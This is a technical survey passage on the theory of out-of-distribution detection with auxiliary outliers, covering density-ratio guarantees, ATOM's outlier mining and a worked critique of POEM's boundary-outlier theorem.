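When the OOD inputs come from D_aux itself, ranking by g is optimal, and the discriminator is nearly perfect on new OpenImages photographs. But on CIFAR-100, the discriminator does much worse than a classifier trained without outliers. The class probabilities c do not depend on D_aux, so they can still help when D_aux represents D_out poorly.

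They can also mislead. An ID image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog has c = 0.5, so its confidence is only 0.48 at r = 10. A clear image at r = 1 has a confidence of 0.70, although it is ten times more typical of the outliers. If an ID input is equally likely to belong to any class, its confidence is 1/K whatever the value of r.

The formulas assume unlimited data, and the results of real training can be far from what they predict. The energy score and the extra class have the same optimal ranking, yet their FPR95 on house numbers differs by eight points. Sharing a network with a classifier also improves a discriminator, lowering its average FPR95 over seven OOD test sets from 23.5% to 19.6%. Outlier exposure, the extra class and the shared networks with a discriminator all had an FPR95 between 18% and 20% when averaged over five combinations of ID data and outliers, compared with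 61% for ordinary training.

### Anomalies relative to a reference distribution

The idea that the outliers determine what counts as unusual predates outlier exposure. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) chooses a reference distribution μ and a threshold ρ, and treats x as anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, where h is the density of the normal data relative to μ. If μ is D_aux and the normal data are the ID data, h is the ratio p_in/p_aux. The paper also covers the case where μ is unknown but can be sampled, as with D_aux in outlier exposure.

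Suppose the normal data lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, and ρ = 0.5. If μ is uniform, h(x) = 2x and every x above 0.25 is normal. If μ has density 2(1 − x), then h(x) = x/(1 − x) and only values above 1/3 are normal. Changing only μ from the first choice to the second therefore makes the values between 0.25 and 1/3 anomalous.

Steinwart and colleagues prove that finding the normal region is equivalent to a classification problem. The classifier is given a mixture of normal examples and samples from μ, in which a share 1/(1 + ρ) is normal, or two thirds for ρ = 0.5. The classifier with the lowest possible error on this mixture accepts x exactly when h(x) > ρ. A sequence of classifiers approaches that lowest error if and only if the regions they accept approach the true normal region. This equivalence is useful when h is unknown, because we can't directly compare an estimated region with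 the true one, but we can estimate its classification error from a test set of normal data and knowledge of μ.

The distance between two regions here is the probability, under μ, of the inputs on which they disagree. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest possible error. How quickly the distance shrinks as excess error falls depends on how much probability μ gives to inputs with h close to ρ. If μ gives probability at most C·t^q to inputs with h within t of ρ, the distance is at most a constant times (excess error)^(q/(1+q)). In the example with uniform μ, q = 1. A classifier that puts the boundary at 0.25 + e instead of 0.25 has an excess error of (2/3)e², so with an excess error of 0.0001 the boundary can be off by about 0.012.

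A uniform μ also explains a weakness of density estimation. Ranking inputs by p_in alone is equivalent to ranking them by how well they can be told apart from uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that there is little reason to expect the difference between CIFAR-10 and noise to help much in detecting photographs from other classes.

### Learning rates with uniform outliers

Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, prove how quickly ReLU networks can learn this classification problem. They train on n normal examples and n′ synthetic anomalies drawn uniformly from the d-dimensional unit cube. Their theorem assumes that

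- the density h is Hölder-continuous with exponent α, where values above 1 mean that derivatives of h are also smooth;
- the probability of inputs whose chance of being normal is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^q;
- training finds the network with the lowest average hinge loss, a common substitute for the classification error, in a class of sparse networks whose size grows with the sample in a specified way.

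With n* for the smaller of n and n′, the excess error is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most a constant times

(1/n*)^(α(q+1)/(d+α(q+2)))

with high probability. No method can achieve a better exponent over all such densities. The bound also suggests using at least as many synthetic anomalies as normal examples, since otherwise their number limits the rate.

The bound shrinks much more slowly with sample size in high dimensions. For α = q = 1, the exponent is 2/(d + 3). In two dimensions, halving the bound takes 5.7 times as many examples. In 119 dimensions, the size of the network-traffic data that Zhou and colleagues use, it takes about 2 × 10^18 times as many. Greater smoothness can compensate for high dimension. If α = d and q = 1, the exponent is 1/2 in any dimension, and halving the bound takes only four times as many examples.

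A detector with a very small excess error may still miss real attacks. Suppose all normal traffic lies in a box half as wide as the cube in each of the 119 dimensions. The box contains only 2^−119, or about 10^−36, of the uniform anomalies. A detector that accepts the whole box makes almost no errors on the training problem, but it accepts every attack whose features lie in the box.

The experiments point to a similar problem. As the training set grew, the network's accuracy on normal traffic and uniform anomalies levelled off as the theorem predicts, but its accuracy on real attacks fell for two of the four attack types. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise realistic traffic, and real attacks also look realistic. They fixed the decline by raising the threshold until the detector rejected 5% of normal validation data. They also had to switch to a three-layer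 network because the 27-layer one based on the theory failed to train.

Probe attacks, which scan a network for weaknesses, were harder to detect when training used more anomalies. The area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.937 with n′ = n to 0.733 with n′ = 30n. This area is 1 for a perfect detector and equals the share of attacks in the test data for random guessing. The theorem does not explain the drop, because its bound implies that extra anomalies bring little benefit, but not that they do harm.

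### Mixing known and uniform outliers

Real outliers can be more informative than noise, but they may not cover every kind of anomaly. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a detector trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. Very low blood pressure is rare in the first group but even rarer in the second. If its density is 0.01 among healthy patients and 0.0001 among the outliers, the ratio is 100, and the detector treats a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy. If half of the training outliers instead come from a uniform distribution with density 1, the outlier density rises to about 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.02, and the detector treats the patient as an outlier.

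If the normal data and the known anomalies occupy neighbouring regions without overlapping, the optimal output jumps from 1 to −1 at the border. A ReLU network cannot approximate this jump closely everywhere, because the network is continuous. Adding uniform outliers also makes the optimal output continuous, provided the two densities are. Lau and colleagues can then prove the same rate as before, apart from logarithmic factors, with n* now the smallest of the numbers of normal examples, known anomalies and uniform anomalies. The jump prevents this proof from working, but not learning in general. For instance, the earlier bound of 199 examples for 1,000 rules does not assume continuity.

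In their experiments, adding uniform outliers improved a standard classifier on 19 of 24 kinds of anomaly absent from training. For denial-of-service attacks in network traffic, it raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.345 to 0.793. Random guessing would give 0.431, so the classifier trained only on a known type of attack had done worse than chance.

### The density-ratio guarantee

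None of these rates bounds the error on an arbitrary D_out. The simplest such bound assumes that p_out(x) ≤ B·p_aux(x) for every x, where p_out is the density of D_out and B is a constant. Then, for any loss that is never negative,

R_out(f) = ∫ loss(f, x)·p_out(x) dx ≤ B·∫ loss(f, x)·p_aux(x) dx = B·R_aux(f).

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, derive the same inequality for classifiers whose training and test inputs come from different distributions but are labelled by the same rule. Here the rule is that every input from D_aux or D_out is an outlier.

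Suppose 1% of the web images in D_aux are house numbers, and D_out contains only house numbers. Then B is 100. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5% on house numbers, the detector must accept at most 0.05% of auxiliary outliers. The bound is tight, because a detector that accepts all house numbers and rejects every other web image has an auxiliary error of 1% and an OOD error of 100%.

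In the realisable case, where some rule in the class makes no errors, this takes about 100 times as many outliers. With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, an auxiliary error of 5% needs 199 outliers, while 0.05% needs

(1/0.0005)(ln 1000 + ln 20) ≈ 19,807.

About 198 of these would be house numbers, roughly as many as the learner would need if it could train on house numbers alone.

If no rule is perfect, the required sample size rises by a factor of B² = 10,000, from 7,924 to about 79 million. The inequality also multiplies the best rule's error by B = 100. If that rule accepts 0.2% of auxiliary outliers, the guarantee for house numbers is no better than 20%, and additional outliers cannot improve it.

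With ten classes, the outlier exposure penalty has a minimum of ln 10 ≈ 2.303, so multiplying the whole penalty by 100 gives a useless bound. But the excess above the minimum is never negative, so the inequality applies to the excess alone. A prediction with confidence of at least 0.61 has an excess of at least 0.57. By Markov's inequality, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.61 is therefore at most the average excess on D_out divided by 0.57. For B = 100, guaranteeing a false positive rate of at most 5% requires an average excess of at most 0.0003 on the auxiliary outliers. If D_in and D_aux overlap substantially, even the optimal prediction will not meet this requirement.

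A finite B greatly shrinks the domain space, because D_out can have probability only where D_aux does, rather than anywhere outside the ID support. With B = 100, a region with 0.01% of the auxiliary outliers can contain at most 1% of the OOD data. If D_aux is continuous, D_out can't put all its probability on a single point, as it does in the lower bound by Garov and Chaudhuri. A rule that rejects nearly all of D_aux works for every remaining D_out, so the learner does not have to identify D_out. For any B, the hypothesis class must still contain a rule that fits both D_in and D_aux.

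### When the ratio has no limit

If D_out assigns probability to a region where D_aux assigns none, B is infinite and the inequality provides no guarantee. Even a finite B can be too large for the inequality to be useful. For attacks spread uniformly over the half-width box in 119 dimensions, uniform outliers give B = 2^119.

If the problem affects only a small share η of D_out, we can assume the maximum loss on that share. For a loss of at most 1, this gives R_out ≤ B·R_aux + η, where B now applies only to the rest of D_out. With B = 100, an auxiliary error of 0.05% and η = 3%, the OOD error is at most 8%. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) likewise assumes that only a small part of the test distribution lies outside the support of the training distribution.

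The ratio can also be unlimited when D_aux covers all of D_out. For example, if D_aux is uniform between 0 and 1 and D_out has density 1/(2√x) there, the ratio grows without limit near 0. A region with auxiliary probability a still has OOD probability at most √a, so an auxiliary error of 0.25% guarantees an OOD error of at most 5%. In the realisable case, 3,962 outliers are enough to choose among 1,000 rules.

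A guarantee is sometimes possible even if D_aux and D_out do not overlap. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes that one can relax the pointwise ratio by comparing the distributions over larger regions. For a given hypothesis class, only the regions that its rules accept matter. Suppose each rule accepts everything from 0 up to some limit, and the ID data lie between 0 and 1, the auxiliary outliers between 2 and 3, and the OOD data between 4 and 5. A rule that accepts any OOD input must accept all the auxiliary outliers, so R_out ≤ R_aux for every rule. If the OOD data instead lie between 1.5 and 1.8, the inequality fails for a rule with limit 1.9, which rejects every auxiliary outlier but accepts every OOD input.

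In practice, outlier exposure relies on this kind of transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the auxiliary dataset disjoint from the OOD test data, so a moderate B is hard to justify in their experiments. The transfer sometimes fails. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network on most tests with new kinds of object, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The paper suggests this is because the digits differ too much from natural images.

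### Conditions that are necessary and sufficient

No published theorem appears to give necessary and sufficient conditions for detection to be learnable with auxiliary outliers. Fang and colleagues characterise learnability for training on ID data alone. Wang and colleagues argue that learning with auxiliary outliers requires weaker conditions, but their bound gives only sufficient ones.

The argument about house numbers and textures also applies to two domains that share both D_in and D_aux, so a form of compatibility is still necessary. The hypothesis class must contain rules that come arbitrarily close to the best risk in both domains at once. A finite B guarantees this if some rule is perfect on D_in and D_aux, but the example with outliers between 2 and 3 shows that B need not be finite.

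The closest result to a full characterisation comes from a related problem. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) studies a learner that receives positive examples, which correspond to ID data, and unlabelled samples from a reference distribution D. The paper assumes that D*, the distribution of all inputs in use (ID and OOD together), satisfies D*(S) ≤ (1/σ)·D(S)^(1/q) for every set S of inputs, with known constants σ and q. For q = 1 this is a density-ratio condition with B = 1/σ, and q = 2 allows square-root bounds like the one above.

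Under this assumption, a hypothesis class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) samples of each kind are enough. With q = 1, σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, that is 4 million samples of each kind per unit of VC dimension. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation fails in this setting, so Lee and colleagues use an iterative procedure with constraints, which may return a rule outside the class.

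The reference distribution differs from outlier exposure's D_aux because it must cover both ID and OOD inputs, and its samples aren't labelled as outliers. The result also characterises which hypothesis classes are learnable under a coverage assumption, but the open question for outlier exposure includes domain spaces where D_aux does not cover D_out.

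## How outliers can reduce the in-distribution data needed

Outliers that surround the ID data help show where those data lie, so they might replace some of the ID examples. *Informative Outlier Matters* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that they can in a simple model with Gaussian ID data. Chen and colleagues published the work in 2021 as *ATOM*, named after their training method, which adds a class for outliers.

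### Locating the data without outliers

In the model, D_in is a d-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates vary independently around the centre μ with standard deviation σ. In high dimensions, nearly all the data lie in a thin shell at distance σ√d from μ. With σ = 1 and d = 65,536, the typical distance is 256, and 95% of ID inputs are between 254.6 and 257.4 from μ.

Every detector in the hypothesis class is a ball that accepts the inputs inside it. D_out can be any distribution with at most a small share of its probability, say 1%, within σ√d + γσ of μ. The margin parameter γ is therefore the width, in units of σ, of the gap between the shell and nearly all OOD data. With γ = 4, at least 99% of OOD inputs are more than 260 from μ. The theorem also covers small adversarial changes to OOD inputs, which require a wider gap, but this example assumes there are none.

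A ball of radius 257 around μ rejects about 8% of ID inputs and accepts at most 1% of OOD inputs. If the centre is off by 3, both figures stay about the same, because an input more than 260 from μ is still more than 257 from the ball's centre. If the centre is off by 16, the ball could accept all the OOD data, because it could all lie 261 from μ in the direction of the error, which is only 245 from the ball's centre. In general, the centre must be within about γσ of μ.

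The natural estimate of μ is the average of the n ID examples, which has an error of about σ√(d/n). For this error to be at most γσ, n must be at least d/γ², ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 65,536 and γ = 4, that is 4,096 examples. With only 256 examples, the error is about 16σ.

### Refining the centre

Suppose the learner has only those 256 ID examples, but also auxiliary outliers on a sphere of radius 320 around μ. It can correct its estimate of μ by counting the outliers that are closer than 320 to each candidate centre. The count is zero for μ itself. If a candidate is off in some direction, outliers far enough out in that direction are closer than 320 to it and count as errors.

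The learner searches all candidates within 16 of the ID average, chooses the one with the fewest errors, and places its acceptance ball there. It only needs enough ID examples for the search area, whose radius is about γ²σ, to contain μ. This takes d/γ⁴ examples, or 256 instead of 4,096, which is fewer by a factor of γ².

### The price in outliers

An outlier counts against a candidate that is off by Δ only if it lies more than Δ/2 from μ in the direction of the error. If the outliers are spread evenly over the sphere, their displacement in any given direction is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 320/256 = 1.25. About 5.5% of them are displaced by more than 2, enough to count against a candidate that is off by 4. For a candidate that is off by 16, the displacement must exceed 8, which happens for only one outlier in 13 billion, so large errors are much harder to detect than small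 ones.

The search area must contain μ, so its radius has to match the error of the ID average. The farthest candidate can then be twice that distance from μ:

| ID examples | Error of their average | Farthest candidate from μ | Outliers that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 16 | 1 in 13 billion |
| 256 | 16 | 32 | about 1 in 10^37 |

Halving the ID data is affordable in this example, but reducing it to a sixteenth is not. The theorem's general bound on the number of auxiliary examples is, up to a logarithmic factor,

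exp(Cγ⁴)/(ν²η²).

The exponent contains γ⁴ because the errors to detect are of size γ²σ, and the tail of a normal distribution shrinks exponentially in the square of the distance. The theorem doesn't specify the constant C. Since γ⁴ is 256 here, the exponential alone would be about 10^11 if C were 0.1 and about 10^111 if C were 1.

The parameter η describes how evenly the outliers surround the ID data. Every part of the sphere must have at least η times the density that uniformly distributed outliers would have. Lowering η from 1 to 0.5 quadruples the bound. If any patch of the sphere has no outliers, η is zero and the bound is infinite. The parameter ν is the share of auxiliary examples that lie on the sphere. Lowering ν from 1 to 0.1 makes the bound 100 times as large.

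If the outliers are exactly uniform on the sphere, the learner can estimate μ by averaging them. The average of 6,400 such outliers is off by about 320/√6,400 = 4, so they can replace 4,096 ID examples. When only a share ν of the auxiliary data lies on the sphere, Chen and colleagues give a bound of about d/(ν²γ²), or 409,600 at ν = 0.1. Averaging is unreliable when the outliers are unevenly distributed. For example, if 10% of them sit at one point of the sphere and the rest are uniform, the average moves by 32.

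The exponential bound gives a number of outliers that is enough for the counting rule, but other methods may need fewer. If outliers lie exactly on a sphere, 65,537 of them in general position determine its centre through a system of linear equations, however unevenly they are spread. This method is impractical because real outliers do not lie exactly on a sphere, but it shows that the model does not inherently require exponentially many outliers.

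Far fewer outliers have been enough in image experiments. Liznerski (2022) reports in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that a single well-chosen outlier gives an AUROC of 79.3% on an ImageNet anomaly detection benchmark.

### Outliers that mirror the in-distribution data

An earlier version of the ATOM paper has a model that needs far fewer outliers. The ID data are again Gaussian around μ, but the OOD data are Gaussian around a point near −μ, and the detector separates the two with a flat boundary through the origin. The auxiliary outliers come from an even mixture of the possible OOD distributions. Reversing an outlier's sign makes it closely resemble an ID example, so the accuracy of the learned direction depends mainly on the total number of ID examples and outliers. Ming and colleagues later used a similar linear model to study outliers near the boundary.

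Let n₀ be a number that sets the noise level, and let ε < 1/2 be the size of the adversarial change to each coordinate. Without outliers, 4ε²√(d·n₀) ID examples are enough to reduce both the share of rejected ID inputs and the worst-case false positive rate to 0.1%. If 4ε²√(d·n₀) outliers are also available, n₀ ID examples are enough to reach the same rates.

This version also proves a lower bound for learning without outliers. If a method has at most ε²√(d·n₀)/(16 log d) ID examples, its two error rates add up to at least about 25% in some instance of the model. The bound shows that outliers are necessary only if this limit exceeds n₀, which requires several hundred thousand dimensions even when n₀ = 1 and ε is close to 1/2. CIFAR images have 3,072 dimensions. With the same n₀ and ε, the limit is then about 0.1 examples, so the bound does not show that outliers are necessary for images of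 that size.

### Mostly easy outliers, with some in-distribution data

A large collection of web images is unlikely to consist only of useful outliers. Most images may be so different from the ID data that any reasonable detector rejects them, and a few may be ID images. Plain training can then fail badly, as the linear model shows. Suppose half the auxiliary outliers are centred at −μ, where the OOD data are, and half at 10μ, far beyond the ID data at μ. Their average is 4.5μ. The learner computes its direction by subtracting the outliers from the ID examples, which with equal numbers of each gives a multiple of μ − 4.5μ = −3.5μ. This is the opposite of the correct direction, so the detector rejects ID inputs and accepts OOD inputs.

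For the ball-shaped detectors, Chen and colleagues consider auxiliary data in which a share ν is outliers on the sphere, an equal share is ID examples, and the rest is easy outliers from a very wide Gaussian around the origin. Suppose ν = 0.1, so the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%, and μ is at distance 100 from the origin and the easy outliers at about 900. The average of the auxiliary examples is then 0.2μ, which is 80 away from μ, so averaging no longer gives a good estimate of μ.

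The counting rule can also favour a wrong centre. The ID examples among the outliers are about 256 from μ, so they count as errors for the correct centre and give it an error of 10%. A centre 200 away has no errors, because every auxiliary example is more than 320 from it. Searching only within 16 of the ID average excludes that centre. Within this range, the ID examples count as errors for every candidate and the easy outliers for none, so 90% of the auxiliary data provide no information.

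The solution is to keep only outliers within a band of distances from the ID average. The average misses μ by at most about 16, so every outlier on the sphere is between 304 and 336 from it. ID examples are about 256 away and easy outliers about 900, so the band excludes both. *Proposition 1* of the ATOM paper proves that this works in general:

- The learner needs about d/γ⁴ ID examples and exp(Cγ⁴)/(ν²η²) auxiliary examples.
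- With high probability, its detector then rejects at most a share exp(−cγ²) of ID inputs, for some constant c.
- Its false positive rate is at most the share of OOD data that the model allows near μ, which is 1% in the example.

The proposition guarantees that suitable values exist for the band, the search radius and the distance used for counting errors, but it gives no way to find them without knowing the sphere's radius. Methods for learning from unlabelled mixtures of ID and OOD data deal with this kind of contamination more directly.

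### The mining rule and its ablation

ATOM applies the same idea to neural networks, with the network's own score in place of distance. Before each pass through the ID data, the algorithm

1. draws N random images from the auxiliary collection;
2. computes the current network's probability of the outlier class for each;
3. sorts the images from the lowest probability to the highest, so that the hardest outliers come first;
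4. skips the first qN images and trains on the next n.

For CIFAR, N was 400,000 and n was 100,000, so q = 0 selects the hardest quarter, q = 0.125 skips the 50,000 hardest images, and q = 0.75 selects the easiest quarter. The motivation was that a network trained on random outliers soon gives most of them an outlier probability near 1, after which they contribute little to training.

Chen and colleagues trained the same type of network with different values of q, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the auxiliary collection. ATOM also trains on adversarially altered outliers, and this was the case in every run. The table gives FPR95 in percent on unaltered images, averaged over six OOD test sets. The columns show the ID data:

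| Outliers selected | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | 2.65 | 51.50 |
| q = 0 | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| q = 0.125 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| q = 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| q = 0.5 | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| q = 0.75 | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

For both CIFAR datasets, skipping the very hardest outliers as well as the easy ones worked best, as the band in the theorem would suggest. Chen and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates of CIFAR images in the auxiliary collection. For house numbers, which have little in common with the collection, the hardest outliers worked best. When they replaced the collection with a version of ImageNet that contains far fewer near-duplicates, using the hardest outliers (q = 0) was best for all three ID datasets.

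On CIFAR-100, even the easiest quarter did 13 points better than random outliers. Avoiding images that resemble the ID data seems to have mattered more there than finding difficult ones. The reverse was true on CIFAR-10, where random outliers did better than the easiest quarter.

Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 2.24% and 1.69% on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. The 17-point difference on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. Chen and colleagues chose q using validation data separate from the test sets. For CIFAR-100 they chose q = 0.5, which gave an FPR95 of 32.30%, compared with 26.91% at q = 0.125.

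The ablation tests how outliers are selected, but not whether they reduce the ID data needed, because every CIFAR network was trained on all 50,000 ID images. Testing the reduction would require training on fewer ID images and checking whether mined outliers make up for the loss.

Later work has moved away from selecting outliers by difficulty alone. Ming and colleagues report better results than ATOM's mining rule without its adversarial training. *DOS* (2023) reports that diversity among outliers is critical, so it selects them from different clusters. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), most studies still sample outliers at random. The CIFAR-10 error rates in the ablation are much lower than those on harder tasks. Shen and colleagues (2026) report an FPR95 of 69.17% for ordinary outlier exposure with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers.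 Their own method lowers FPR95 to 63.57%, but it also lowers AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%.

### One Gaussian, with outliers on all sides

The theorem's reduction in ID data depends on the data forming a single round cluster with equal variation in every dimension. The average of the ID examples is inaccurate only because small errors in 65,536 coordinates add up. If the data varied in only 100 directions, about 100/16 ≈ 6 examples would locate the centre well enough, and there would be little reason to replace them with outliers. If the data formed several separate clusters, a single ball would fit them poorly because it would also accept whatever lies between them.

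The theorem also requires the detector to work for the worst possible D_out. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over a sphere of radius 261 around μ, almost none would lie far in the direction of the error in the estimated centre. A detector that accepts only inputs within 258 of the average of 256 ID examples would then reject practically all OOD inputs and about 2% of ID inputs, without any auxiliary outliers. The 4,096 examples are necessary only because all OOD inputs might lie in the direction of the error.

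The assumption that outliers lie on all sides of the sphere is the hardest to justify for images. If one side has none, nothing rules out a ball that has shifted in that direction, and D_out may lie there. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) similarly criticizes mining methods for assuming that the auxiliary collection can be arbitrarily large and covers the area around the decision boundary. Mining only selects outliers from the collection, so it cannot supply them for a side where the collection has none.

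## Whether outliers near the boundary are worth more

Mining methods train on hard outliers because these are supposed to teach a network more than easy ones. Ming and colleagues support this idea with a theorem for their mining method, POEM. The theorem bounds the error of a simple detector. As the outliers get closer to the boundary between ID data and outliers, the bound improves, but a short calculation shows that the detector itself gets worse. In experiments, boundary outliers have sometimes helped neural networks, mostly when the networks also trained on ordinary outliers.

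### The boundary score and posterior sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that x is an auxiliary outlier rather than an ID input, and let f(x) = ln(p(x)/(1 − p(x))) be its log-odds. The boundary score is

G(x) = −|f(x)|.

The highest possible score is 0, for an input that is equally likely to be ID or an outlier. An outlier that the model recognises fairly easily (p = 0.95) scores −2.9, and one that it confidently misclassifies as ID (p = 0.02) scores −3.9. POEM therefore ranks the easily recognised outlier higher, whereas ATOM with q = 0 would train on the misclassified one first.

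The true f is unknown, so POEM estimates it as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features in the network's last hidden layer and w is a vector of weights. Bayesian linear regression, with target values of 3 for outliers and −3 for ID examples, gives a posterior distribution over w. Before each pass through the ID data, POEM draws one w from this posterior, computes the boundary scores of 400,000 images from the auxiliary collection and selects the 50,000 with the highest scores. It trains the network on these with the energy loss, then uses the new features to update the posterior.

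The random draw allows images with uncertain estimates to be selected. Suppose image A has an estimated log-odds of 1 with almost no uncertainty, while image B has an estimate of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A greedy rule always prefers A because its estimate is closer to the boundary at 0. With random draws, the log-odds of B fall between −1 and 1 about 24% of the time, and B then ranks above A.

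### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses a linear model like the one in the earlier version of the ATOM paper. In d dimensions, the features of ID inputs have the Gaussian distribution N(μ, σ²I) and those of auxiliary outliers N(−μ, σ²I). A detector is a vector θ, and it accepts x when θ·x is positive. The true boundary, where the two densities are equal, is the flat surface through the origin at right angles to μ. The learner computes the average a of n ID examples and the average b of n outliers, and uses

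θ = (a − b)/2.

For an ID input, θ·x is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ||θ||. The detector therefore rejects it with probability Q(z), where

z = μ·θ/(σ||θ||)

and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. By symmetry, the false positive rate on D_aux is also Q(z). The largest possible z is ||μ||/σ, which requires θ to point in the direction of μ.

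In this model f(x) = −2μ·x/σ², so |f(x)| is the distance of x from the true boundary multiplied by 2||μ||/σ². Let ε be an upper limit on the average of |f(x)| over the selected outliers. Theorem 6.1 of Ming and colleagues states that, with high probability and for ||μ|| much larger than σ,

z ≥ (||μ||² − σ^(1/2)·||μ||^(3/2) − σ²ε/2) / (2·√((σ²/n)(d + 1/σ) + ||μ||²)).

The numerator grows as ε falls, so outliers closer to the boundary give a better bound.

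The numerator comes from a lower bound on μ·θ = (μ·a − μ·b)/2. The term μ·a has mean ||μ||² and standard deviation σ||μ||/√n, and the probability that it differs from its mean by more than σ^(1/2)·||μ||^(3/2) is at most 2e^(−n||μ||/(2σ)). The average of 2|μ·x|/σ² over the outliers is at most ε, so |μ·b| ≤ σ²ε/2. When μ·a is within that distance of its mean, μ·θ is therefore at least half the numerator. The square root in the denominator is an upper bound on the length of θ, which has a part along μ and a part due to sampling noise.

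The published argument for that upper limit contains a mistaken claim that the squared length of the noise in a exceeds (σ²/n)(d + 1/σ) with probability at most e^(−d/(8σ²)). This squared length has mean σ²d/n, so with σ = 1 and d = 1,000 it exceeds that threshold almost half the time. The theorem's bound still holds for outliers near the boundary, because taking half the difference of two averages also halves the squared noise. The squared length of θ is then about ||μ||²/4 + σ²d/(2n), well below the theorem's bound of ||μ||² + σ²d/n.

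### A better bound for a worse detector

The reader can check what happens to the detector with σ = 1, ||μ|| = 3, d = 1,000 and n = 100. Start with ordinary outliers, drawn at random from D_aux. The expected value of θ is μ. Each coordinate of θ has a noise variance of 1/200, because it combines 200 samples, so the squared length of the noise over 1,000 coordinates is about 5. The squared length of θ is therefore about 9 + 5 = 14, and

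z = 9/√14 = 2.41,

which gives an error of 0.8%.

Now suppose that all 100 outliers lie exactly on the true boundary. They have no component along μ, so the expected value of θ is only μ/2, while the noise is the same as before. The squared length of θ is about 2.25 + 5 = 7.25, and

z = 4.5/√7.25 = 1.67,

which gives an error of 4.7%, nearly six times as high.

The theorem ranks the two cases the other way round. For outliers on the boundary, ε = 0 and the lower bound on z is (9 − 5.20)/(2√19.01) = 0.44. For ordinary outliers, the average of |f| is about 18, which makes the numerator 9 − 5.20 − 9 = −5.20, and a negative lower bound guarantees nothing useful. The same calculation works for outliers at any distance from the boundary:

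| Distance of outliers from the boundary | z | Error | Theorem's lower bound on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 4.7% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 0.09 |
| 3 (the average for ordinary outliers) | 2.41 | 0.8% | none |
| 6 | 2.69 | 0.4% | none |

The two differ because the proof uses the size of μ·b but not its sign. Outliers lie mostly on the far side of the boundary from μ, so μ·b is negative and subtracting it increases μ·θ, by 9 for ordinary outliers. The proof allows for the opposite case, in which the outliers lie on the ID side and subtracting μ·b reduces μ·θ by 9. Lowering ε rules out this hypothetical decrease, but it also removes the increase that ordinary outliers provide.

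In this example, the learner would do better to ignore the boundary outliers. If it sets θ = a, the noise has a squared length of 10, so z = 9/√19 = 2.06 and the error is 1.9%. Adding outliers with no component along μ weakens the signal more than it reduces the noise. The learner would need 400 ID examples and 400 boundary outliers to do as well as it does with 100 ID examples and 100 ordinary outliers. A different threshold would not help either. If the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, its false positive rate is 0.08% with ordinary outliers and 4.5% with boundary outliers.

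Boundary outliers are also scarce. The proof assumes that ε is at most 1, which in this example means an average distance of at most 1/6 from the boundary. Only about one auxiliary outlier in 650 is that close, so finding 100 of them would take a pool of about 65,000.

### Learners that can use boundary outliers

The calculation applies to a learner that averages its samples, but other learners can gain from boundary outliers. In the same model, a learner could reconstruct the boundary if it knew which outliers lay exactly on it. The boundary is a 999-dimensional surface through the origin, so 999 such outliers in general position determine it. The learner could then use the ID examples to tell which side to accept, and its error would fall to 0.13%, the lowest possible. However, a learner must already know a good deal about the boundary to know which outliers lie on it.

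Outliers near the boundary are also valuable to a learner that looks for a rule with no training errors. Suppose the inputs are numbers, all positive ones are ID, and the outliers are uniform between −1 and 0. The learner accepts everything above the largest outlier. With 99 random outliers, the largest is on average 0.01 below the boundary. A single outlier at −0.01 works as well, and adding outliers further away doesn't change the learner's rule.

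In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, a theoretical study of data selection, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) give a more general answer for linear classifiers. Their inputs come from a single Gaussian, and a flat boundary divides them into two classes. They compare rules that keep a fixed share of the training examples based on distance from an estimate of the boundary. When data are abundant, the labels are correct and the estimate is accurate, keeping the examples nearest the boundary gives the lowest error. If the labels come from an imperfect rule, keeping the farthest examples is best. In their simulations with few examples, training on all of them beat keeping only the nearest.

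Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, works out how many hard examples to keep. For P examples in N dimensions, with P much larger than N, the best choice is the 2N examples nearest the boundary. With 40 dimensions and 40,000 examples, that means keeping only 80. The error of a classifier trained with the squared loss then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P). When P is much smaller than N, the best choice is an intermediate share of the easiest examples if the boundary estimate is excellent, and all the data if it is not.

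The calculation for POEM's model has 200 samples in 1,000 dimensions, a setting where hard examples are a poor choice. But these theories don't carry over directly to outlier exposure. They cover selection from both classes, whereas POEM keeps all the ID data and selects only outliers. The advantage of the 2N hardest examples also depends on measuring difficulty with the true boundary, which has yet to be learned. And because a network's features change during training, it is not obvious which regime applies.

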